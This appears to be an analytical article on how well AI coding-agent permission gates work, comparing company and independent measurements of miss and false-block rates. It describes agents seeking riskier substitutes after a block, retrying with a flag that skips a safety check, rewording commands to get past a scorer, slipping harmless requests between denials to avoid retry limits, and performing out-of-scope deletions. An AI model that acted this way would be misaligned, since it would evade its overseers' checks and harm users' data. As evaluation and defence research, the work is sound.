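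The reason given for a block affects what the agent can do next. Codex's reviewer returns a rationale, but in most Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic, the agent now receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". An agent that picked the wrong upload address by mistake would presumably find the right one faster if the refusal specified which part of the command triggered the block.

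Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution on its own after more than half of denials. In their illustrative snapshot, four of the seven denied actions led to a safer alternative and three to a question for the user. The recovery rate suggests that blocks cause limited disruption, but it is little evidence of their accuracy, because an agent can recover from a mistaken block as well as from a correct one.

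Letting the agent try again also gives it more chances to get a harmful action past the scorer. Suppose the scorer misses one in ten versions of a harmful command, and each rewording is an independent try. An agent gets through 27% of the time with three tries (1 − 0.9³) and 88% of the time with 20. Real retries are not independent, but more of them still raise the chance of getting through, and both products cap retries.

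Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either number. Codex aborts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. It has the second limit because any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count, so an agent that put a harmless request between its attempts would never reach three.

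False blocks alone should rarely trigger these limits if they fall at random. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 acceptable actions to produce 20 false blocks, and the chance that three given acceptable actions in a row are all blocked is about 1 in 16 million. When a session does hit a limit, the cause is therefore probably systematic, either because the agent keeps trying to get something it shouldn't have or because the scorer lacks the same fact each time. Anthropic considers missing context the usual explanation, typically a company server that nobody has listed as trusted.

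In an unattended run, nobody is available to step in. In March, Anthropic ended the process when such a run reached the limit. According to the current manual, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. The user therefore doesn't return to a job that has stopped, but an agent that keeps trying blocked actions is no longer forced to stop.

### When the scorer gives no answer

Sometimes the scorer times out, refuses the request or returns something the program can't read. The gate can then either block the action (failing closed) or run it (failing open). If it fails open, an attacker who could make the scorer crash could get a harmful action past the gate.

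According to Anthropic, Claude Code fails closed, denying an action if the scorer's response doesn't parse, if a separate safety check refuses the scorer's request, or if the company's server sends no verdict. It may end the turn after ten such responses in a row. The first Codex reviewer also denied the action after a timeout. OpenAI now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The change is sensible because an agent that mistakes a network fault for a judgement may abandon a good plan.

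A system that fails closed blocks actions whenever its scorer fails, regardless of their risk. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, the failure can repeat until the customer's account has access to the scoring model. Claude Code makes one exception, for reports from a second agent that has finished delegated work. The scorer normally reviews that work before the first agent reads the report, but if the scorer is unavailable, the report arrives anyway with a note to verify it. The second agent has already acted by then, so withholding its report would protect less than blocking a command does.

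### What a false block costs

In the best case, a false block only delays the agent slightly, because it reads the refusal and tries another route. Anthropic relies on this to make its error rate tolerable. If a long task sends 200 acceptable commands to the scorer and the false-block rate is 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If every false block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail needlessly.

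A false block can do more damage when an agent runs unattended. Vorwerck describes a Nuro agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. A false block early in the night does little damage if the agent can do the step another way. If it can't, Codex may stop and wait for a user who is asleep, and Claude Code may work until morning on the rest of the task with that step missing.

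The action an agent substitutes for a blocked one can also be riskier. Anthropic describes an incident at its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The gate stopped it. Anthropic's log has similar cases, including one in which a safety check failed before a deployment and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. Neither case began with a false block, but a refusal obstructs an agent trying to finish its task much as a failed upload does. A gate that wrongly blocks an upload to the internal drive could push the agent towards the public site, and the gate would then have to catch that second attempt. Trębacz and colleagues see the same pressure in Codex and watch for attempts to game the reviewer. Their recovery figure doesn't show how often the agent's first substitute was riskier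 than the action it replaced.

Wrong blocks probably do the most harm by leading users to bypass the gate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people bypass any safeguard that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. They studied an automatic reviewer that comments on finished code, and chose to let it miss somewhat more real bugs so that developers would trust its comments. They weighed the value of each correct finding against the reader's time and the damage from a false alarm. Noise matters more for a gate than for a commenter, because a developer can ignore a wrong comment but not a wrong block. Misses also matter more, since the harm may be done before anyone looks.

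Anthropic's figures show how far users go to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had pre-approved shell commands, including 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter, which has much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode (with the permission checks off), and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure combines a drastic step with a mild one, so it overstates how many people had turned the checks off.

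All of this was a reaction to manual prompts, most of which concerned harmless commands, so it isn't evidence that users abandon a scorer because of its mistakes. But a false block causes the same irritation, and users have an equally quick way to avoid it. Because auto mode ignores broad allow rules, a frustrated user may leave it altogether. The scorer then reviews nothing, so one mistake about a company server can end its protection against every other kind of harm.

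Both companies offer narrower remedies. A Claude Code user can approve one blocked action for a retry, or describe a trusted server in the settings. By default the scorer trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to it, so an agent pushing code to another repository owned by the user's company is blocked until someone adds that repository to the settings. OpenAI advises customers to widen the sandbox for safe, common work before they instruct the reviewer to approve many routine requests. Customers also add restrictions. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health told the reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

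### Why a denial count doesn't settle it

The payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were increasingly turning to bypass mode. Gusto found that roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. Anthropic reads this as evidence that the scorer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks.

The number fits that reading, but it could also arise if every denial were a mistake. Suppose that no agent at Gusto ever proposed a harmful action, that each session sent 26 commands to the scorer, and that the false-block rate was the 0.4% Anthropic measured on its own traffic. About 10% of sessions (1 − 0.996²⁶) would then have at least one denial, and every denial would be a mistake. If the sessions were much shorter, or the scorer more accurate on Gusto's work, most of the denials could be correct. The figure also doesn't count misses, so it could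 be 10% even if the gate missed nearly every harmful action.

One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the scorer rarely stopped him and was right when it did. His account is better evidence than the count because he knew what he had asked for, but it covers only his own work. The other blocks are harder to judge because nobody saw what the commands would have done.

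## How often deployed gates err

Counting a gate's mistakes requires a separate judgment of which actions it should have blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this for their own products, and several academic groups have independently tested the same products. Published miss rates range from under 1% to 93%, mostly because the testers chose very different actions.

### Anthropic's tests of March 2026

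Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on three sets of actions. It measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. It also generated 1,000 attempts to send data out, such as web requests carrying sensitive data and pushes to untrusted repositories, many of them disguised.

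| | False-block rate, real traffic | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass raises the number of data thefts that get through from 18 to 57 in 1,000 and more than doubles the number of overeager actions missed.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", because those actions came from agents that were trying to help. It corresponds to nine misses in 52, and chance has a large effect on a sample that small. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate *p* in *n* cases runs between

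(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 9/52, the interval runs from 9% to 30%. The true rate could be one miss in eleven or nearly one in three. The false-block rate is much better determined, at 0.3% to 0.5%, because it rests on 10,000 calls.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The test set includes only overeager actions that someone noticed. If unnoticed ones are also harder for the scorer to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone checking the 10,000 calls individually, and if it counted every block as a mistake, the true false-block rate is slightly below 0.4%. The rate could well be higher outside Anthropic, for example at a company that hasn't told the scorer which servers it trusts.

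### Testers against the scorer

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of auto mode with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

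| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic published the figures 800 and 6, and the other two follow from the totals. The right-hand column suggests that a tired human reviewer would catch little that the scorer missed, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

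The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The study also gives no false-block rate for the testers or the scorer, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the 89% reflects the scorer's performance on easier cases.

People do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Some of the overreach was also mild. Thirty of the 34 participants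 approved an unrequested call to the airport, so most of the misses on that action were probably deliberate.

When coding agents ask for approval, they usually show the user a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives delivery pressure, as well as fatigue, as a possible reason for repeated approvals.

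For a second group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions first. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them. A gate that refers doubtful actions to a person can therefore flag every overreaching action and still let nearly half of them through.

### Attacks and flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic gave the scorer more context, such as whether a repository is public or holds uncommitted work. Apollo then retested with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The updated scorer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

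The result on the unseen attacks is the most useful, because it shows that the scorer learned more than the examples Apollo supplied. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the hardened version, so a stricter gate could account for some of the gain. The company also warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

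In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. These rates measure the combined resistance of the agent and its safeguards. With the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the gate had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Without safeguards, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Codex's safeguards prevented more than two thirds of the successes. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

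Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If auto mode caused the safety systems to flag more harmless sessions, for instance because those sessions contained blocks, its percentage would drop even if it prevented nothing. The comparison is encouraging, but the tester study is better evidence because its scorer and the people judged the same commands.

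### OpenAI's tests of April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues measured how often Codex's reviewer stops work in a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions from March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox, about the same proportion as in their snapshot of 720 reviewed actions and seven denials. Users had approved these requests, so the remaining 0.9% is a false-block rate if those approvals were right. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the denials were probably correct.

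The 0.9% looks worse than Anthropic's 0.4%, but Codex's reviewer sees only the actions that its sandbox doesn't already allow.

OpenAI had too few dangerous actions in its real traffic to measure misses, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, and missed the other 9.7%. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside addresses. The denial rate was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block and that the researchers often agreed with the reviewer, which in effect casts doubt on some of their own labels.

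The reviewer also scored 96.1% on a test called MonitoringBench, where a whole session counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. This standard is much easier to meet, because a reviewer that caught each harmful step only half the time would catch at least one of five independent steps 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), possibly after the first four had done their damage. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of synthetic cases, so readers can't calculate an interval like the one for Anthropic's 52.

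### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, reported far worse results. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request has a clear purpose but may not specify the exact targets. The most specific requests name a single job, and the vaguest mention only a range of tickets that "could use attention". For every request, a reference answer lists the targets the agent may act on and those it must leave alone.

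Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with auto mode on and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model labeled each action by comparing it with the reference answer. A human annotator checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

| | All 253 actions | The 160 that reached the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 115 | 64 |
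| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 89 | 47 |
| Miss rate | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| False-block rate | 19.8% | 31.9% |

The difference between the columns comes from 93 file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the scorer. Fifty-one of these edits were unauthorised. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it often edited the file where the test environment kept its list of jobs or stored objects. The agent was using whichever tool was available, not trying to evade the gate.

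In the benchmark, removing an entry from that file counts as deleting the object. On a real cloud service, the objects are stored on the provider's servers, and editing a local list would usually leave them intact. The gap matters more for teams that control their infrastructure through project files, where a later automatic step may apply the edit. The 81% therefore fairly describes this test environment, but the 70.3% is a better measure of the scorer.

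In the right-hand column, the scorer blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it scored (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%), so its verdicts on these tasks barely depended on whether the action was authorised. They did depend on how dangerous the setting looked. When Ji and colleagues moved the same kinds of request from low-impact to high-impact systems, the false-block rate over all actions rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

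Some of the false blocks are repeats, because the agent retried blocked service restarts one at a time and each refusal counted as another false block. Even so, the gate only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8% with auto mode.

### Rules the scorer had never been shown

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, explain much of this result. They ran the AmPermBench requests through Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Each product's scorer judged the actions of that product's agent. A program, not a language model, labelled an action out of scope if any target it named was missing from the reference answer.

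| Product | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. The difference was not large enough to rule out chance in any of the three products. The table is a poor basis for ranking the products, because the agents proposed different actions and in different numbers. Yang and colleagues also set Codex to review commands inside its sandbox, which it normally doesn't review.

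The scorers aren't fully consistent either. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's scorer three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the scorers had no access to the rule that made the action wrong, because it appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, one user asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the scorer approved.

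To test whether the missing rules caused the errors, Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions without running them. They changed only the request, adding one sentence that stated its scope. For a file clean-up, the sentence permitted deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and a named component, but it did not list those files.

| Product | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
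|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures come from a new run on the original requests, so they differ slightly from the earlier table. Codex has a range because Yang and colleagues ran its misses twice. Its drop in false blocks was not quite statistically significant.

Adding the sentence reduced both false positives and misses because it gave the scorers information that separates the two groups of actions. Changing the cutoff cannot reduce both. When the rules were not stated, neither a stronger checker model nor more context reliably reduced misses.

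Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the actions under a common procedure based on Qwen Code's scorer. Tool outputs became useful once the rules were explicit, lowering the combined miss rate from 9% to 2%. Most of that gain came from job cancellations. A cancellation command contains only the job's identifier, and the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier query. Even with the rule stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without that result, compared with 4% when it was included.

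The experiment estimates how much accuracy is lost by withholding tool outputs from a scorer, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's, at least for actions that refer to their targets by number. It can't show whether the added resistance to prompt injection justifies that loss, because Yang and colleagues didn't plant any instructions in what the scorers read.

Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. With the scope stated, its reviewer usually gave out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating, as it did for 76 of 84 in one run. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In nearly all 16 approvals, it cited the action's small scale, limited scope or reversibility. OpenAI's policy lets low risk make up for weak authorisation, so OpenAI may have intended some of these approvals, even though the benchmark counts them as errors.

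The scope sentence also changed the agents' behavior. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the sentence included, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, 91 of the 384 tasks had ended with out-of-scope changes. Stating the scope may therefore prevent more harm by changing what the agent does than by improving what the gate blocks.

Real users will find it harder to state the scope than the researchers did. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the same reference answers that defined the labels, so the rules were bound to be complete and correct. In Yan's study, a third group of 35 participants could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until the actions came up,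 and the group blocked less overreach than the people who judged every action without rules. Those rules were much coarser than Yang and colleagues' sentences, but users would show the same reluctance to commit if a product depended on them to state the scope.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

Even when the user's intent is clear, a scorer may lack information about what a command does. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task is paired with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran Claude Code's auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the scorer, so the results concern auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own scorer.

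With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no gate. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions of those tasks. In one case, the user asked for a database migration with "make migrate". Auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables, although nothing in the request or the command indicated that it would.

Making the scorer stricter doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' text-only approver reduced harm to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. Their proposed system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed. It reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of the twins. As with the scope sentences, new information reduced both errors. However, Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the tasks that favour it. A tool that detects the isolated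 copy could also delay its damage until the command runs in the real workspace.

In a broader set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without a gate. These are percentages of all tasks, including those in which the agent never tried anything harmful, so they can't be compared with a miss rate. The ungated agent also ran in different software, which may account for part of the difference.

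Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, found a similar pattern with research guardrails for agents that operate a desktop. Here, people labelled the actions using the same information the guardrail had. The best guardrail correctly judged every action from ordinary tasks, but only half of those from tasks where the danger depended on the state of the computer, such as a browser history containing entries the user needed to keep. In 45 complete tasks of that kind, it reduced unsafe completions only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%).

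### Why the figures differ

The largest miss rates and the smallest describe different actions, judged by different people.

| Test | What counted as harmful | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that someone objected to | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9%, if users' approvals were right |
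| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions outside a reference answer | 81% | 19.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 143 actions outside a reference answer | 54–93% | 10–37% |

Most of the harmful actions behind the companies' figures are ones that a person would recognise as wrong from the request and the command. In AmPermBench, the wrong target often looks just like the right one. A hypothetical gate might miss 10% of violations that are visible in the transcript and 80% of those that depend on an unstated rule. If one violation in ten depended on an unstated rule, the gate would miss 17% of violations overall. If the share were 132 in 143, as in Yang and colleagues' test, it would miss about 75%. The companies' figures and the independent ones could therefore both be accurate.

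The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. Most of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's traffic test were presumably routine, and a gate can allow a routine command without working out exactly what the user authorised. AmPermBench consists of deletions, cancellations and restarts, so even its authorised actions resemble the ones a scorer is instructed to block. On a separate set of banking and office-chat tasks, Yang and colleagues measured false-block rates of about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

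Whether a gate's failure to enforce unstated rules should count against it depends on what the gate is supposed to do. Ji and colleagues say their labels mechanically apply the limits in each prompt, but Yang and colleagues found that most of the decisive limits were not in the prompts. If a request doesn't mention ownership and the scorer can't look up who owns a job, the scorer has no basis for allowing one cancellation and blocking another. Blocking both would eliminate the misses but also stop all the legitimate work.

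Anthropic's strict standard for authorisation makes that defence less convincing. Two of AmPermBench's four task types closely resemble actions that Anthropic lists as ones to block, the vague branch clean-up and the job cancelled on a guess. A scorer that applied the standard consistently would have blocked most of the guesses, including the lucky ones that the benchmark counts as authorised, so it would have had a high false-block rate and a low miss rate. The scorer instead blocked about 30% of both the authorised and the unauthorised group, which is consistent with neither a strict nor a generous reading of the request.

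Anthropic can fairly claim that auto mode stops far more clearly dangerous commands than a person clicking through prompts, and that it rarely interrupted the company's own staff. OpenAI can also claim a low interruption rate and good results on synthetic examples of dangerous actions, though the number of examples is unknown. Neither company has shown that its miss rate holds for customers who make vague requests. The independent researchers have shown that the scorers can't reliably infer unstated limits, but do much better when the limits are stated. Their tests don't show that most harmful actions get through in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately collected the hardest cases.

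None of these evaluations measures misses on a random sample of ordinary users' actions. To do that, reviewers would have to check the allowed actions as well as the blocked ones, and know enough about each user's intentions to recognise a violation. If 1% of the actions that reach a scorer are harmful, they would have to review about 5,200 actions to find another 52 harmful ones.

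## Choosing a cutoff from base rates and costs

The share of a gate's blocks that are correct depends on its miss rate, its false-block rate and the base rate, which is the share of all actions that should be blocked. None of the companies' published tests measured the base rate. The best cutoff also depends on the base rate, and on how bad each kind of error is.

### From error rates to precision

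Call the base rate π, the recall R and the false-block rate F. Of N judged actions, πN are harmful, and the gate blocks a share R of them. The other (1 − π)N are acceptable, and the gate blocks a share F of those. Precision is the number of correct blocks divided by the number of all blocks, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, Claude Code had 83% recall on overeager actions and a 0.4% false-block rate. The table applies these rates to 100,000 judged actions.

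| Base rate | Harmful actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

As the base rate falls, the number of correct blocks falls in proportion, but the number of false blocks hardly changes because nearly all the actions are acceptable in every row. Half the blocks are correct when about 1 action in 210 is harmful. At lower base rates, most blocks are mistakes.

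At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising recall from 83% to 100% would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-block rate would raise it to 29%. The 83% estimate is based on only 52 harmful actions, but this uncertainty has little effect on precision, which stays between 15% and 19% across the 95% interval for recall (70% to 91%). These figures assume that the scorer would catch the same share of harmful actions in everyday traffic as it did among those 52.

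### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the same problem in systems that scan a network's activity records for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

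He then imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million activity records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would have 58% real alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his site.

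He had to assume the base rate and called for someone to measure it. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most of them would no longer trust a device if half its alarms were false.

### Test sets with too many attacks

Many tests of agent monitors hide the effect of base rates because a large share of their examples are harmful. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

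The researchers also trained detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, and at its chosen cutoff it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of other sessions. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% did, its precision would be 0.4%. These detectors review finished sessions instead of holding actions, but the same formula applies.

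Two monitors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ greatly in precision. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, on recorded agent runs, once with a Llama model and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. But under the monitor's standard decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

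Papers that report precision often assume a high base rate. *StepShield* (2026) tests a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The paper reports a precision of 60% "at realistic base rates", but this figure uses the 8.1% base rate in its own test set. With the same error rates, precision would be 15% at a base rate of 1 in 100 and under 2% at 1 in 1,000.

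### How errors build up over a run

A small error rate per action can become a large one per run. If each of *n* acceptable actions has the same chance F of a false block, and the blocks are independent, the chance that all of them get through is (1 − F)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false block is therefore:

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a run with 100 judged actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block, and a run with 500 has an 87% chance. The shorter run averages 0.4 false blocks and the longer one averages 2.

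Misses build up in the same way. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, an agent that submits 500 actions to the gate has a 39% chance of submitting at least one harmful action. If the gate misses 17% of harmful actions, the chance that at least one runs is about 8%, not counting retries.

False blocks are unlikely to be independent, because they often share a cause, such as a company server that nobody has listed as trusted. Suppose that nine runs in ten have a false-block rate of 0.1% per action and the tenth, which uses the unlisted server, has a rate of 3.1%. The average is still 0.4%, but only 18% of 100-action runs contain a false block, compared with 33% if false blocks were independent. A run with the unlisted server has about three false blocks on average. Clustering therefore causes trouble for fewer users, but makes those users more likely to reach the limit at which the gate stops the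 agent or calls for a person.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this effect. In the experiments, one agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, such as a password for deploying software. Before each of the second agent's outputs, a linear probe read its activations and flagged the call if a leak seemed imminent. Raghav set the cutoff to flag 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If false flags were independent across calls, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one, but 59% did.

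That is still far too many if each flag shuts the agent down. Raghav found a stricter cutoff that flagged only about one such episode in twenty, but it caught just 21% of leaking calls, down from 82%. A developer therefore has to decide what a flag will do before choosing the cutoff. The rate per action matters if a flag sends one action for review, while the rate per run matters if it ends the run.

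### A cutoff from costs

Suppose the score is a calibrated probability *p* that an action is harmful. If the gate allows the action, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of letting a harmful action run. If the gate blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false block. Blocking is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × C_false block < p × C_miss

Rearranging this gives the cutoff:

block when p > C_false block / (C_false block + C_miss)

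*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also includes the costs of correct decisions. The cutoff is 0.50 if the two errors cost the same, 1/11 (about 0.09) if a miss costs ten times as much as a false block, and about 0.01 if it costs a hundred times as much. At cutoffs this low, the gate blocks many actions that are probably acceptable. Elkan gives the example of a bank that reasonably refuses a large card payment that is most likely genuine.

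All the costs need the same baseline. A correct block also makes the agent retry, for example, so leaving out that cost exaggerates the benefit of blocking. If every block causes one retry and a harmful action is as bad as H retries, the exact cutoff is 1/H instead of 1/(1 + H). The difference is negligible when H is 100, but not when it is 2. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known data set on bank loans. Its cost table listed a cost for denying a loan to someone who would have repaid it but none for denying one to someone who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

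Under the formula, a cutoff of 0.8 is right only if a false block is four times as costly as a miss (C_false block is 0.8 of the total and C_miss is 0.2). The score behind the Codex cutoff of 80 in *Add guardian approval MVP* must therefore have been something other than the probability of harm.

*POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' plans, contains a clearer case of a 0.8 that isn't a probability. The system approves plans that score at least 0.80, with higher scores meaning safer plans. The 979 approved plans had only four different scores (0.810, 0.855, 0.990 and 1.000), which came from weights that a person had assigned to categories of action. Raising the cutoff to 0.805 would therefore reject none of these plans, while raising it to 0.82 would reject 105.

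### Keeping costs out of the scorer's prompt

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested how scorers respond when told that misses are especially harmful. Four language models reviewed 720 proposed code changes, half of which failed their tests. Each model estimated the probability that a change would fail and decided whether to accept it. In some prompts the two errors counted equally. In others, accepting a bad change counted ten times as much as rejecting a good one, and the prompt stated the resulting cutoff of about 0.091.

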